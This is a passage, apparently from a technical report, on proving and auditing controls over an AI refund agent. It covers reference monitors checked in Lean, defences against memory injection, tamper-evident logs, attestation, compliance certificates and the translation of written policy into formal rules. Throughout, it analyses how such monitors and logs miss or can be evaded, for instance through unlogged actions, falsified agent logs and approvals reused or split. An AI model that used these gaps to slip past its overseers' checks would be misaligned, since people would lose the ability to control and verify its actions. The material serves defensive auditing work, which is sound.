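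Jones (2017) posted the study's abstract to a mailing list on system safety, and Faria (2017) replied that it might mislead without a further passage. According to that passage, all the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified components. They were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, or the shim, the thin layer of ordinary code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

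So the proofs prevented the kinds of bugs they were meant to prevent. According to a University of Washington lecture on Verdi, etcd, a similar product without such a proof, has had bugs in the kind of consistency guarantee that Verdi's proof covers. The lecture also lists what Verdi's users must trust: the shim, the proof checker Coq, the programming language OCaml and the operating system. The 16 bugs come from three academic prototypes, and a commercial product with more users might have had its shim tested more thoroughly, but they are still the best direct evidence of where to look for faults in a system with a proof.

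In the shop's system, the shim is the code that receives a tool call, extracts the amount and order number, gets a decision from the monitor and contacts the provider. The mix-up between pounds and pence would be a shim bug. The specification needs as much scrutiny as the shim. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, warns that a specification may promise too little or too much, and gives the example of whether a request takes effect at most once. The shop had this problem when a payment timed out, the agent retried and the provider paid twice.

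### What Lean accepts and what it cannot check

Recent papers on agents are now fairly careful about this boundary. David and colleagues distinguish between checking a derivation in Lean and applying its result to a real system, which requires assumptions about that system. Their central theorem has the same form as the refund theorem. Whatever events an agent proposes, the ones the monitor lets through satisfy the contract, which sets the agent's permitted targets, actions, budgets and disclosures. Lean does not check that a real installation filters events this way, and David and colleagues supply no implementation to examine.

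David and colleagues list every theorem beside its Lean counterpart and the assumptions behind it. The list shows how little some of the machine-checked theorems establish. One states that the monitor gives the same result for the same sequence, which is true of any mathematical function. Another assumes that two conditions imply each other and concludes that they are equivalent. A third covers agents whose tools change over time, and in its concrete version a deployment is "safe" if a variable called the mediation flag is set to true. Setting that variable in Lean does not stop a real reporting tool from paying a refund. David and colleagues label these results as assumption schemas or models, but a buyer who hears only that Lean has verified a dozen theorems would overestimate what has been proved.

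Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, deal with an agent's long-term memory, where text from a malicious web page can wait until a later session. Their system hides untrusted memories from the agent behind opaque references. To read one or pass it to a sensitive tool, the agent must go through a gate, which displays the exact content and asks a person or a second model to confirm it. One of their two theorems is a relative of noninterference. Take two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, whose untrusted content may differ in any way. Write shown(r) for everything the gate displayed in run r together with the decisions it received, and acts(r) for what the agent did:

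```
if shown(r₁) = shown(r₂), then acts(r₁) = acts(r₂)
```

Under the theorem, untrusted content can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. The theorem assumes that the gate displays content faithfully, that the system labels data by its true source, and that stored content never changes. It does not account for timing. Nor does it assume that the reviewer makes good decisions, so it still holds if an attacker persuades the reviewer to accept a harmful memory.

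Jiang and colleagues checked the core for a single user in Lean. They have only paper proofs for their results about communities that share memories, including all the probability estimates, and for part of the procedure for confirming many items at once. They list ten points at which the Lean model differs from the written specification. They also report that the main theorems use only two standard axioms and that no proof contains a step left unproved, which Lean allows. They state that none of this establishes that a deployed program matches the model. Until the paper is published, outsiders can obtain the Lean files only on request, which limits independent checking.

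The other theorem guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. It needs the stronger assumption that whoever accepts a value intends that value for that tool. A model acting as reviewer may not satisfy this assumption. In the paper's tests on a benchmark of delayed memory attacks, no attack succeeded with a model as reviewer, but that result is a measurement and not part of the proof.

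Confirmation applies to a value and a tool, and the agent may reuse it without asking again. If the shop's manager confirms the order number of the broken coffee machine and the amount of £240 for the refund tool, the agent could pay the same refund twice, because both arguments would still be confirmed values. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system authorises values and not whole transactions, so the shop would still need its single-use approvals and the separate proof about them.

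## When a security audit is feasible

The refund proof depends on keys, records and software that an outsider normally cannot see. Suppose the vendor runs the agent on its own servers and tells the shop that every refund above £200 in March had its own approval, and the shop hires an auditor to check. Whether the auditor can verify the claim depends mostly on what the vendor fixed and recorded before March began.

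### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

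Yue Zhao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a firm that states, "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each one must fall within a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the exact file. The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the approvals, and a mail gateway logs what it delivered.

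One email matches in all three logs and complies. Another went to a press address after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server has no record of approving it. If that server's log is complete, this email refutes the claim for the whole month. The server's log for the hour relevant to a third email is lost, so nobody can tell whether that email was approved. The gateway also delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, but people share the account, so the agent may not have sent it. Supporting the claim requires accounting for every email.

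Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if the log format omits a field that a rule needs, an auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains. For example, if the shop's log omits approval numbers, the auditor cannot tell whether two £240 refunds relied on the same approval.

### What the auditor needs from the vendor

For the refund agent, the auditor needs six things:

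| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed boundary around the system | The vendor can attribute a bad refund to a part that the audit never covered |
| A complete list of channels through which the agent can act | The auditor checks the refund tool but misses the reporting tool, whose key can also pay refunds |
| Pinned versions of policy, code and configuration | The auditor examines a £200 limit, but for one week in March the limit was £500 |
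| Access to the source code and proofs | The auditor cannot find out what the theorem covers or what it assumes |
| Records that the operator cannot silently alter | The vendor can delete a bad refund before the auditor arrives |
| Evidence that the running software is the examined software | The proof may be about a program that never handled a refund |

Access to the source and proofs is the easiest requirement to arrange, because the monitor is small and the model can stay secret. Lean can recheck the proof automatically, but a valid proof may establish very little, so the auditor's main work is to read the theorem and its assumptions. A list of the channels through which the agent can act is harder to compile, so in practice it is a list of the keys that can move money or send email.

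### Design on a date and operation over a period

Accountants distinguish between how a company designed a control and how the control worked in practice. The distinction is central to SOC 2, an examination in which an accounting firm reports on the controls of a company that provides services to others. The audit firm I.S. Partners explains that a Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a specific date, while a Type II report adds whether they operated effectively throughout a period. A Type II report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by Blanco and Best on the US Department of Labor's website. The standard is "reasonable assurance" that the company met its commitments, which falls short of certainty.

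For the reference monitor, the Type I question is whether the policy, code and keys in place on 1 March would have stopped an unapproved £240 refund. The proof is excellent evidence for part of the answer. The Type II question is whether they stopped such refunds from March to August. Suppose the monitored payment service fails on 14 May, and an engineer gives the agent a direct key to the payment provider for the afternoon to keep refunds going. The proof remains valid and the Type I report remains true, but nothing checks the refunds made that afternoon.

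A Type II audit could easily miss this. KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* describes fieldwork on a sample of days across the period. If the auditor picks 25 of the 184 days from March to August at random, there is an 86% chance of missing 14 May. The report's scope may also be limited, because the vendor's management describes the system under examination and may "carve out" services that it buys from other companies. If management carves out the payment provider, the report does not cover the provider's controls over refunds.

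### Recomputing every decision

An auditor can check every decision a deterministic monitor made, rather than a sample. For each decision, the log has to contain the proposed call, the facts the monitor read (including the time) and the versions of the policy and code. The auditor runs the same version on the same inputs and compares the results. If they differ, the log is wrong, a different version was running, or the decision depended on something nobody recorded. The auditor can also rebuild the list of open approvals step by step from the log and check that no two refunds used the same one.

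Recomputing policy decisions takes little compute. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) measured 1.1 milliseconds per decision in a prototype with a fairly simple policy. At that speed, a million decisions would take about 18 minutes. Rerunning the model would take far more compute, even with reproducible inference, and would show only that the model makes the same choices again.

Recomputation shows that the monitor applied its policy to the recorded inputs. If the monitor treated pounds as pence, the recomputation repeats the error. It also covers only the decisions in the log, so it cannot reveal the refunds of 14 May, which the auditor can find only by comparing the log with the payment provider's statement.

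### The number of clean tests needed

An auditor who cannot examine the control has to test the agent's behaviour from outside. Suppose the agent breaks the refund rule with probability p in each trial. The probability of n independent trials without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs enough clean trials that an agent with exactly that violation rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

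```
(1 - 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956
```

The audit needs about 30,000 trials with no violations, or about 47,000 if the auditor wants to allow for one. Even if the audit finds no violations, a business that handles 1,000 complaints a day could still have one about every ten days.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Testing 300 complaints 100 times each does not meet this assumption, because the agent may fail on a complaint that is not among the 300. A fraudster also violates it by looking for a wording that works and then using it every time, so a low violation rate on ordinary complaints is little evidence that the fraudster will fail. The vendor would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

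The proof about the monitor avoids these problems because it covers every possible call. Parts without a proof, such as the email classifier, still need testing.

### What a tamper-evident log can show

The auditor has to know that nobody has rewritten the log. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But the vendor could repair the chain by recomputing all the later hashes, so someone outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of a recent hash that the repaired chain wouldn't match. Digital signatures add evidence of which key signed each entry. Nian and colleagues rank logs by these protections, starting with none, then append-only, then hash-chained, then signed.

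None of this shows that the log is complete. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove it by comparing two possible histories, which for the shop might look like this:

| | Refunds paid | Approvals | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a, b | Both approved | a, b |
| History 2 | a, b, c | None for c | a, b |

The vendor's claim is true in the first history and false in the second. The log, including its signatures, is identical in both because the agent never wrote an entry for c. Any method that uses only this log gives the same result in both cases, so the auditor can't safely use it to conclude that the claim is true. The auditor needs a record from someone else, such as the payment provider.

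Agents rarely come with such a record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. One framework, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but records neither the three calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls had no effect, but an investigator would not learn from the records that the model had attempted them.

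Dai and colleagues also made another framework falsify its own log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The hash chain still verified every time. They then kept a second ledger outside the framework, recording its calls to the model and its actions on its environment. On a separate set of runs, comparing the log with this ledger revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set, where three human readers judged each record without the ledger, a majority recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones.

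The ledger result is strong evidence for keeping a second record, although each test record contained only one alteration. A vendor that controlled both records could falsify both so that they matched.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an action write the receipt. It acknowledges that even if every receipt is genuine, whoever stores them may leave some out when the owner requests them. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require all of them to collude.

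### Checking which software is running

Remote attestation addresses the last condition in the table. When a server starts, a protected part of its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. The auditor compiles the examined source code and compares the hash of the resulting file with the signed one. This works only if compiling the same source always produces an identical file. If the hardware is sound, a match shows that the examined program started on that machine.

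The hash covers only what the hardware measured. If the monitor later loads its policy from a database, the match does not confirm the £200 limit unless the monitor also reports a hash of the policy. The match also does not show that every refund went through that machine. Rhodes and Kang note that attested software can still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions.

### Certificates for runs and actions

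Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company called AlphaBitCore, propose issuing a certificate for each run. A validator receives a contract (who may do what, under which policy and until when), the signed trace, and the information needed to replay the run. It then checks five conditions:

- An unexpired and unrevoked contract authorised the run.
- The gateway, which acts as the reference monitor, allowed every action with an effect.
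- Nothing took effect after a denial in that branch of the run.
- The hashes, signatures and order of the trace are intact.
- The recorded inputs match the replay information.

A theorem bounds the chance that an attacker obtains a certificate for a run that broke the underlying guarantees. In simplified form:

```
P(false certificate) ≤ P(broken cryptography)
                       + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock
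```

The ε terms are the chances that an action never reached the trace, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Good cryptography makes the first term on the right negligible. The other terms depend on the installation, and Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. To secure the trace, they let only one component hold the keys for making changes, and that component must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

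In tests, the validator rejected every trace that the researchers had altered and every trace that recorded an action skipping the gateway. But it can't detect an action that was never recorded in the trace, like the refunds of 14 May. A certificate also doesn't show that the contract was a good one.

The running overhead is low. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 65.9% on a task that took 4.1 milliseconds but 4.4% on a batch of 50 parallel tasks. A typical trace compressed to 1.1 kilobytes, although the tool results and documents needed for replay could add ten to a hundred times as much. Nian and colleagues' system, which checks each call and writes signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Since a model often takes seconds to respond, a customer would not notice either delay. Both measurements come from research systems, and Rhodes and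 Kang used a single machine.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a cryptographic proof of compliance to each action. A compiler turns the policy into an equation that holds exactly when the action complies. Conditions joined by "and" become sums, and conditions joined by "or" become products. For the shop's rule, let `large` be 0 for refunds of up to £200 and 1 for larger ones:

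```
large × ((amount - approved_amount)²
         + (order - approved_order)²) = 0
```

A £240 refund with a £240 approval for the same order gives 0 and complies, while a £230 approval gives 100 and the refund fails. For a compliant refund, the agent supplies a short proof that it has values that satisfy the equation. The payment provider can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, if the shop prefers, without seeing the approval.

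This equation alone would let the agent invent an approval, so the policy must also require something the agent cannot forge, such as the manager's signature. Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy is the right one or that the compiler is free of bugs. He lists measuring the resources needed to produce proofs as future work. An auditor who can see the shop's records has little need for this method, because recomputing the decisions is simpler. The method would be more useful between companies that do not want to show each other their data.

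### Should agents follow fixed workflows?

Data Protection Report, a legal blog, argues that companies should define an agent's workflows in advance, restrict it to explicitly approved interfaces, and control its use of tools with ordinary code. It is responding to a security vendor that considers SOC 2 insufficient for AI, partly because "An AI agent decides at runtime what tools to use." The blog compares good controls to those in a modern aircraft, which stop a pilot from making certain dangerous manoeuvres.

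The obvious objection to a fixed workflow is that it removes much of the reason for using an agent. A customer may send a photo of the wrong machine, mention a second order halfway through or ask for a replacement instead of a refund. If engineers had to specify every sequence of steps in advance, the shop would be writing conventional software with a model filling in some of the fields. Neither side measures how much usefulness a fixed workflow loses or how much safety it adds.

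An audit of the refund rule requires a fixed set of tools, the keys behind them and the rules for their use, but not a fixed workflow. The theorem covers every finite sequence of calls, so the agent may read records, issue refunds and send emails in any order. The blog's requirement of approved interfaces is therefore justified, but its requirement of predefined workflows is stricter than auditing needs. Its own comparison supports the weaker requirement, since the pilot has room for judgement but may use only certain switches. A fixed workflow makes more sense where the rule is about the order of steps, as when a bank must verify a customer's identity before it opens an account.

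### Levels of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Higher levels give the auditor more access and rely less on what the company claims:

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of several model versions through an interface, some internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
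| 2 | Partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample |
| 3 | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Also hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

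Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion.

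The refund agent's auditor needs full access to the monitor, the policy and the keys, which would be unusual at level 1, but hardly any access to the model. That should make the audit much cheaper than one of a frontier developer, although no source gives a price. Because the access is narrower, the audit can support conclusions only about refunds, not about the agent's behaviour in general.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating an audited part as representative of the whole. A vendor might obtain a good report on the refund agent's main version while a large customer uses a version with extra tools. Each report must therefore identify the installation it covers.

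### Where an audit is not feasible

An agent with unrestricted access to a command line can write and run new programs, so nobody can list everything it might do. The auditor can still check the restrictions around it, such as whether data can leave the machine only through one proxy and only to approved addresses. But even a complete log is not enough to determine whether a permitted file edit is malicious, because someone has to judge the edit's content. Tether also encountered this limit.

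When an agent uses third-party tools, other companies hold part of the evidence. Suppose the shop's email tool passes messages to a marketing service. The shop's log ends at the handover, and the service may change what it does with the messages without telling anyone. Nian and colleagues note that when several companies run parts of a system, each may hold only part of the trace. The shop can require the missing records by contract. Without them, the auditor can confirm which messages the shop handed over but not where they went.

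Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, sometimes because of a change as small as a new tool or a looser filter. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The vendor can replace the model every day without affecting the theorem about the refund rule, but a new tool, key, policy or version of the monitor needs a new check. If the vendor's release system reruns the proofs, compares the new policy with the old one and records the new hashes before anything goes live, an auditor can keep up with daily releases. If engineers can change the live configuration by hand, as on 14 May, the auditor's report may no longer describe the live system.

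## Turning written rules into a formal policy

An auditor who recomputes every decision can confirm that the monitor followed its formal policy. But the shop has to comply with its handbook, its contracts and consumer law, which are in ordinary language. Somebody has to translate those texts into the policy. The refund proof doesn't cover the translation, because it starts from the formal rule.

### One sentence from the handbook

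So far the refund rule has had a clear £200 limit. Suppose the handbook instead says, "Refunds may be given where reasonable, with approval for large amounts." Whoever turns that sentence into code has to make at least six choices.

| Wording | What to decide | One possible choice | A consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may be given" | Are refunds only permitted, or sometimes required? | Only permitted | An agent that refuses every refund complies |
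| "where reasonable" | Which facts make a refund reasonable? | The customer reports a fault within 30 days, and the refund is no more than the price paid | A gift that stayed in its box for 31 days gets no refund |
| "large amounts" | What is the threshold, and does it apply per refund, order or customer? | More than £200 per refund | Two refunds of £150 on one order need no approval |
| "approval" | Who may approve, when, and for how long? | Any manager, before payment, for one refund | A manager can approve her own refund |
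| (none) | Are there exceptions? | No | The shop may break the law |
| (none) | What happens if a fact is missing? | Deny | Large refunds stop when the approval database is down |

The missing exception matters because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 generally entitles British consumers to a full refund if they reject faulty goods within 30 days. If no manager approves the £240 refund for the broken coffee machine, the monitor will keep denying it. The monitor then complies with the policy, and the policy is a fair reading of the handbook, but the shop breaks the law. A human clerk might have known about the customer's right and found a manager.

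The effect of a missing fact depends on small details of the code. In Datalog, anything the engine cannot derive counts as false. Here is the earlier refund rule, followed by a safer version:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Above200(a), not HasApproval(a).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not AtMost200(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The two rules are equivalent as long as every call includes an amount. If the amount is missing, the engine can derive neither Above200 nor AtMost200. The original rule then produces no denial, so a monitor that allows actions by default lets the refund through, while the safer version denies it. Palumbo and colleagues had to close a similar gap in their information-flow rules, where a check on every destination would have passed automatically if the destination field was empty.

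### Compiling a document into guard code

A programmer who translates the rules into code by hand can ask the handbook's author what a vague word like "large" means. But hand-coding is slow, and programmers tend to cover only part of a long document. One research team, for example, wrote an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles simulated medical records and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules.

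*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to turn a written policy into code in two stages. First, a language model lists the policy passages that restrict each tool, with examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Then a model turns the examples into tests and writes a guard, which is Python code that runs before the tool. If the guard fails a test, the model revises it until all tests pass or the attempts run out. People can review both the list and the code. No model is involved in the guard's decisions once the agent is running.

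They tried this on the airline policy from an earlier version of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages the researchers had assigned to each tool, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the document, a combined score fell from 0.80 to 0.65. They consider missed passages the more serious problem, because an expert can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one.

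The researchers then ran the guards on 61 tests they had written for the six tools that change data. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of the tests with the researchers' own list of passages and 75% with the automatic list. With the researchers' list, the pass rate for the worst tool was 54%. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. The researchers attribute this to invented code that stopped guards from running to the end.

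*PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a competing system, adds that these guards have no access to the conversation. If so, they cannot check whether a customer agreed to a cancellation, which the airline's policy requires.

### Drafting rules with a checker in the loop

Mondl and colleagues instead use Gemini 3 Pro to draft Cedar policies. A program first derives a schema from the agent's tool definitions, listing the available actions and their data types. Once the model has drafted the policies, Cedar's own tools check them for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, conflicts and rules that can never have an effect. If the tools find errors, the model gets the error messages and up to three more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the result matches the original text.

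Mondl and colleagues tested the method on the 88-rule medical policy. An agent working under the 23 hand-coded rules broke none of them in 300 recorded runs, but the Cedar policies would have blocked 167 of those runs. They take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. That is plausible, but a mistranslated rule can also block runs, and nobody checked which blocks were right. In addition, 14 of the 29 rules that blocked something came from the earlier team's server code, not from the policy text.

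Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the defects in such drafts directly. Their compiler restricts the model to a fixed vocabulary. People first define a set of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and a model matches each clause of the policy to a condition and to the tools it should restrict. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules survive. Before the vote, ordinary code compares each candidate rule with the tool definitions. For the airline and retail policies, it found these defects:

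| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that the agent needs in order to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
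| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

In the retail policy, the clause "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. A larger frontier model made fewer such errors, but one of its airline rules would have blocked all 14 tools.

The percentages are based on candidate rules from five repeated drafts, so one misreading can be counted up to five times. After merging duplicates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. The check also examines each rule separately, and Yu and colleagues show that two rules can each pass it and still block each other.

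Some rules are structurally sound but still wrong. In a telecoms policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a formal rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent that had no monitor. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. A shop could replay its own rules over old complaints, but somebody would first have to decide which complaints the agent had handled properly.

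With the compiled rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Yu and colleagues measured this against their own hand-made encoding of the policy, which required a fresh confirmation for each change. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the 66.3% drops to 36.8%, so nearly half of the airline violations measured without the rules depend on how the confirmation clause is interpreted.

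### Contradictions and gaps

The kind of solver that compares two Cedar policies can also find gaps and conflicts within one set of rules. Suppose the shop permits refunds below £200 without approval and refunds above £200 with approval. The solver can look for an approved refund that no rule permits:

```
exists r:  Refund(r) and HasApproval(r)
           and not (amount(r) < 200)
           and not (amount(r) > 200)
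```

It returns the example of a refund of exactly £200, which the agent could never pay. It can also find a refund that one rule permits and another forbids, but it can't determine which rule the shop meant to take priority. In Cedar, the forbid rule always overrides the permit rule, so a conflict may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

Yu and colleagues describe a more demanding method, VeriGuard, in which a verifier proves that the policy code satisfies a formal contract for every input. But somebody still has to derive the contract from the document, and the verifier cannot detect mistakes in that step.

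### Coverage and faithfulness

Software can determine whether the formal text is well formed, consistent and free of redundant rules. Palumbo and colleagues, who also use a model to translate documents into Datalog, add two checks that compare the formal text with the original. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the document has at least one formal rule, and faithfulness means that every formal rule is justified by the document. They state that the translation has no formal guarantee, since a model may omit a clause, invent a rule or get a condition wrong.

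A reviewer checks coverage of the handbook sentence by taking the phrase "with approval for large amounts" and looking for the rule that implements it. The reviewer checks faithfulness by taking the £200 in the rule and looking for its source. The handbook contains no such number, so somebody with authority has to confirm it. A model can suggest matches, but its suggestions are not proof, and neither was the original translation.

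The airline benchmark shows how both checks can fail. Its policy allows the agent only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested do not enforce this. The agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns in which they used tools, whether or not the monitor was running. The benchmark doesn't score this rule, so the results did not show that it was missing from the Datalog version.

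The effect of omitting a requirement depends on the policy's default. The Cedar policies by Mondl and colleagues include a rule that allows whatever no other rule forbids, so the agent may do anything the drafting model failed to restrict. In a policy that denies by default, an omitted permission blocks legitimate work, which somebody will probably notice.

Faithfulness is harder to judge, and two careful teams can disagree. From the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the compiler by Yu and colleagues produced a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for every basic-economy booking. The rule by Palumbo and colleagues still lets the tool upgrade the cabin if the flights and dates stay the same. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is broader than the clause. They also require a separate confirmation for each change, while Palumbo and colleagues accept any earlier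 confirmation in the conversation, even one for another booking. A syntax checker or solver would accept all of these rules.

Some requirements have no tool call to attach a rule to. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that policies also require steps before or outside a guarded action. If the handbook tells staff to ask for a photo before rejecting a complaint, an agent can break that rule just by telling the customer no in a message.

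### Claims of mathematical certainty

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for formal policies, promising "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and firms that are "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". It proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms, in which compliance officers write rules in English and Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic, translates them into Lean. When a trading agent proposes an order, the system treats "this order satisfies the rules" as a conjecture and lets the order through only if Lean can verify the conjecture.

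If Lean accepts the proof, the order satisfies the formal rule, provided that Lean works and the facts about the order are correct. A model that merely reviews orders cannot offer this guarantee. Whether the order also satisfies the written rule depends on the translation. One of the paper's sample rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This could limit each trade or the day's total, and "available" could refer to capital at the start of the day or at the moment of the trade. Lean would accept a formal rule based on any of these readings. The paper's sample order also has no exact value until it executes, because it is for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price.

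Rashie argues that Lean's error messages let Aristotle correct its own mistakes, such as confusing strictly and weakly decreasing sequences. This works in mathematics when the theorem is already fixed, because a proof based on such a mistake fails. In a policy, the mistake may be in the statement itself. If Aristotle writes "less than 10%" where the officer meant "at most 10%", the rule still compiles and Lean doesn't detect the error. The paper concedes that correctness is relative to the formalised statement, and calls the translation layer the system's main vulnerability. It gives no error rate for translated policies. Its roadmap leaves that measurement to a trial phase, which would compare the system's verdicts with human compliance reviews.

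The regulation contains terms that Lean cannot evaluate. The US Market Access Rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage their risks, and to block orders above "appropriate" preset thresholds. Lean can verify that an order is below $10 million but not that $10 million is an appropriate limit for the firm. Rashie argues that a filter stopping 99.9% of bad orders would fail the requirement that controls be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". But that phrase concerns who controls the system, and "reasonably designed" is a lower standard than perfection. A proof therefore does not guarantee compliance, and a broker may be able to comply without one.

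In the approach's defence, many rules are numeric or procedural and need little interpretation. Once a broker has set its thresholds, a deterministic control can reject larger orders by comparing two numbers, which it does better than a person or a model. Much of the airline policy is similar. It allows at most five passengers per booking, cancellation within 24 hours, and compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight.

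But numeric rules often come with a condition that needs judgement. After 24 hours, the airline allows some insured customers to cancel for health or weather reasons, so applying the policy requires interpreting what a customer writes. In some of the benchmark's tasks, a customer who booked by accident later calls it a "change of plans".

A firm can also replace a vague word with a number, as the shop did when it chose £200 for "large". That makes the rule enforceable, and an auditor can check it. But the Lean proof only assumes the firm's capital limit, so if a regulator later asks why the firm considered that limit appropriate, the firm will need a record of who chose it and why.

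## Why a proven control may still be insufficient

Suppose the shop has met every condition so far. Its monitor checks the true amount of each refund and blocks any above £200 that lacks a separate approval. A fraudster then orders fifty coffee grinders at £199 each, claims that every one arrived cracked, and gets £9,950 back while keeping the grinders. No manager approved these refunds, but the policy didn't require it and the theorem about large refunds still holds, because each refund was below £200.

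The shop adopted the approval rule to avoid paying people who were owed nothing. The induction proof started from the rule, so it could not show that the rule was enough to prevent such payments.

### Adding a cumulative limit

The obvious repair is to limit totals as well as single refunds. Let U(c) be the total of unapproved refunds that the shop has paid to customer c in the last 30 days, and V the total of unapproved refunds that it has paid to everybody today. The new invariant is:

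```
for every customer c:   U(c) ≤ £200
for the whole shop:     V ≤ £1,000
```

The monitor now allows an unapproved refund of x to customer c only if U(c) + x ≤ £200 and V + x ≤ £1,000. The payment and the update of both totals happen in one indivisible step. The invariant holds at the start because both totals are zero. The check keeps them within their limits after every payment, and the passing of time can only lower them, so the invariant holds after every run. The amount x must be positive, because a "refund" of −£150 would lower both totals and make room for another £150 of refunds.

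The shop also keeps its old guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that when a policy is narrowed to permit fewer actions, it still excludes everything it excluded before, as long as the enforcement doesn't change.

A fraudster with one account now gets one free grinder a month. With fifty accounts, the fraudster can still collect £9,950, but the daily limit allows only five refunds, so it takes ten days instead of an afternoon.

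The monitor can still allow small refunds to people who are not owed them. A customer whose £40 kettle is undamaged can write that it arrived cracked. The order, the amount and the two totals the monitor has are all correct, but they could be the same for a customer whose kettle did arrive cracked, so no rule that uses only these facts can tell the two customers apart. The shop could lower the limits further, but that would also delay refunds for honest customers.

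### A missing rule

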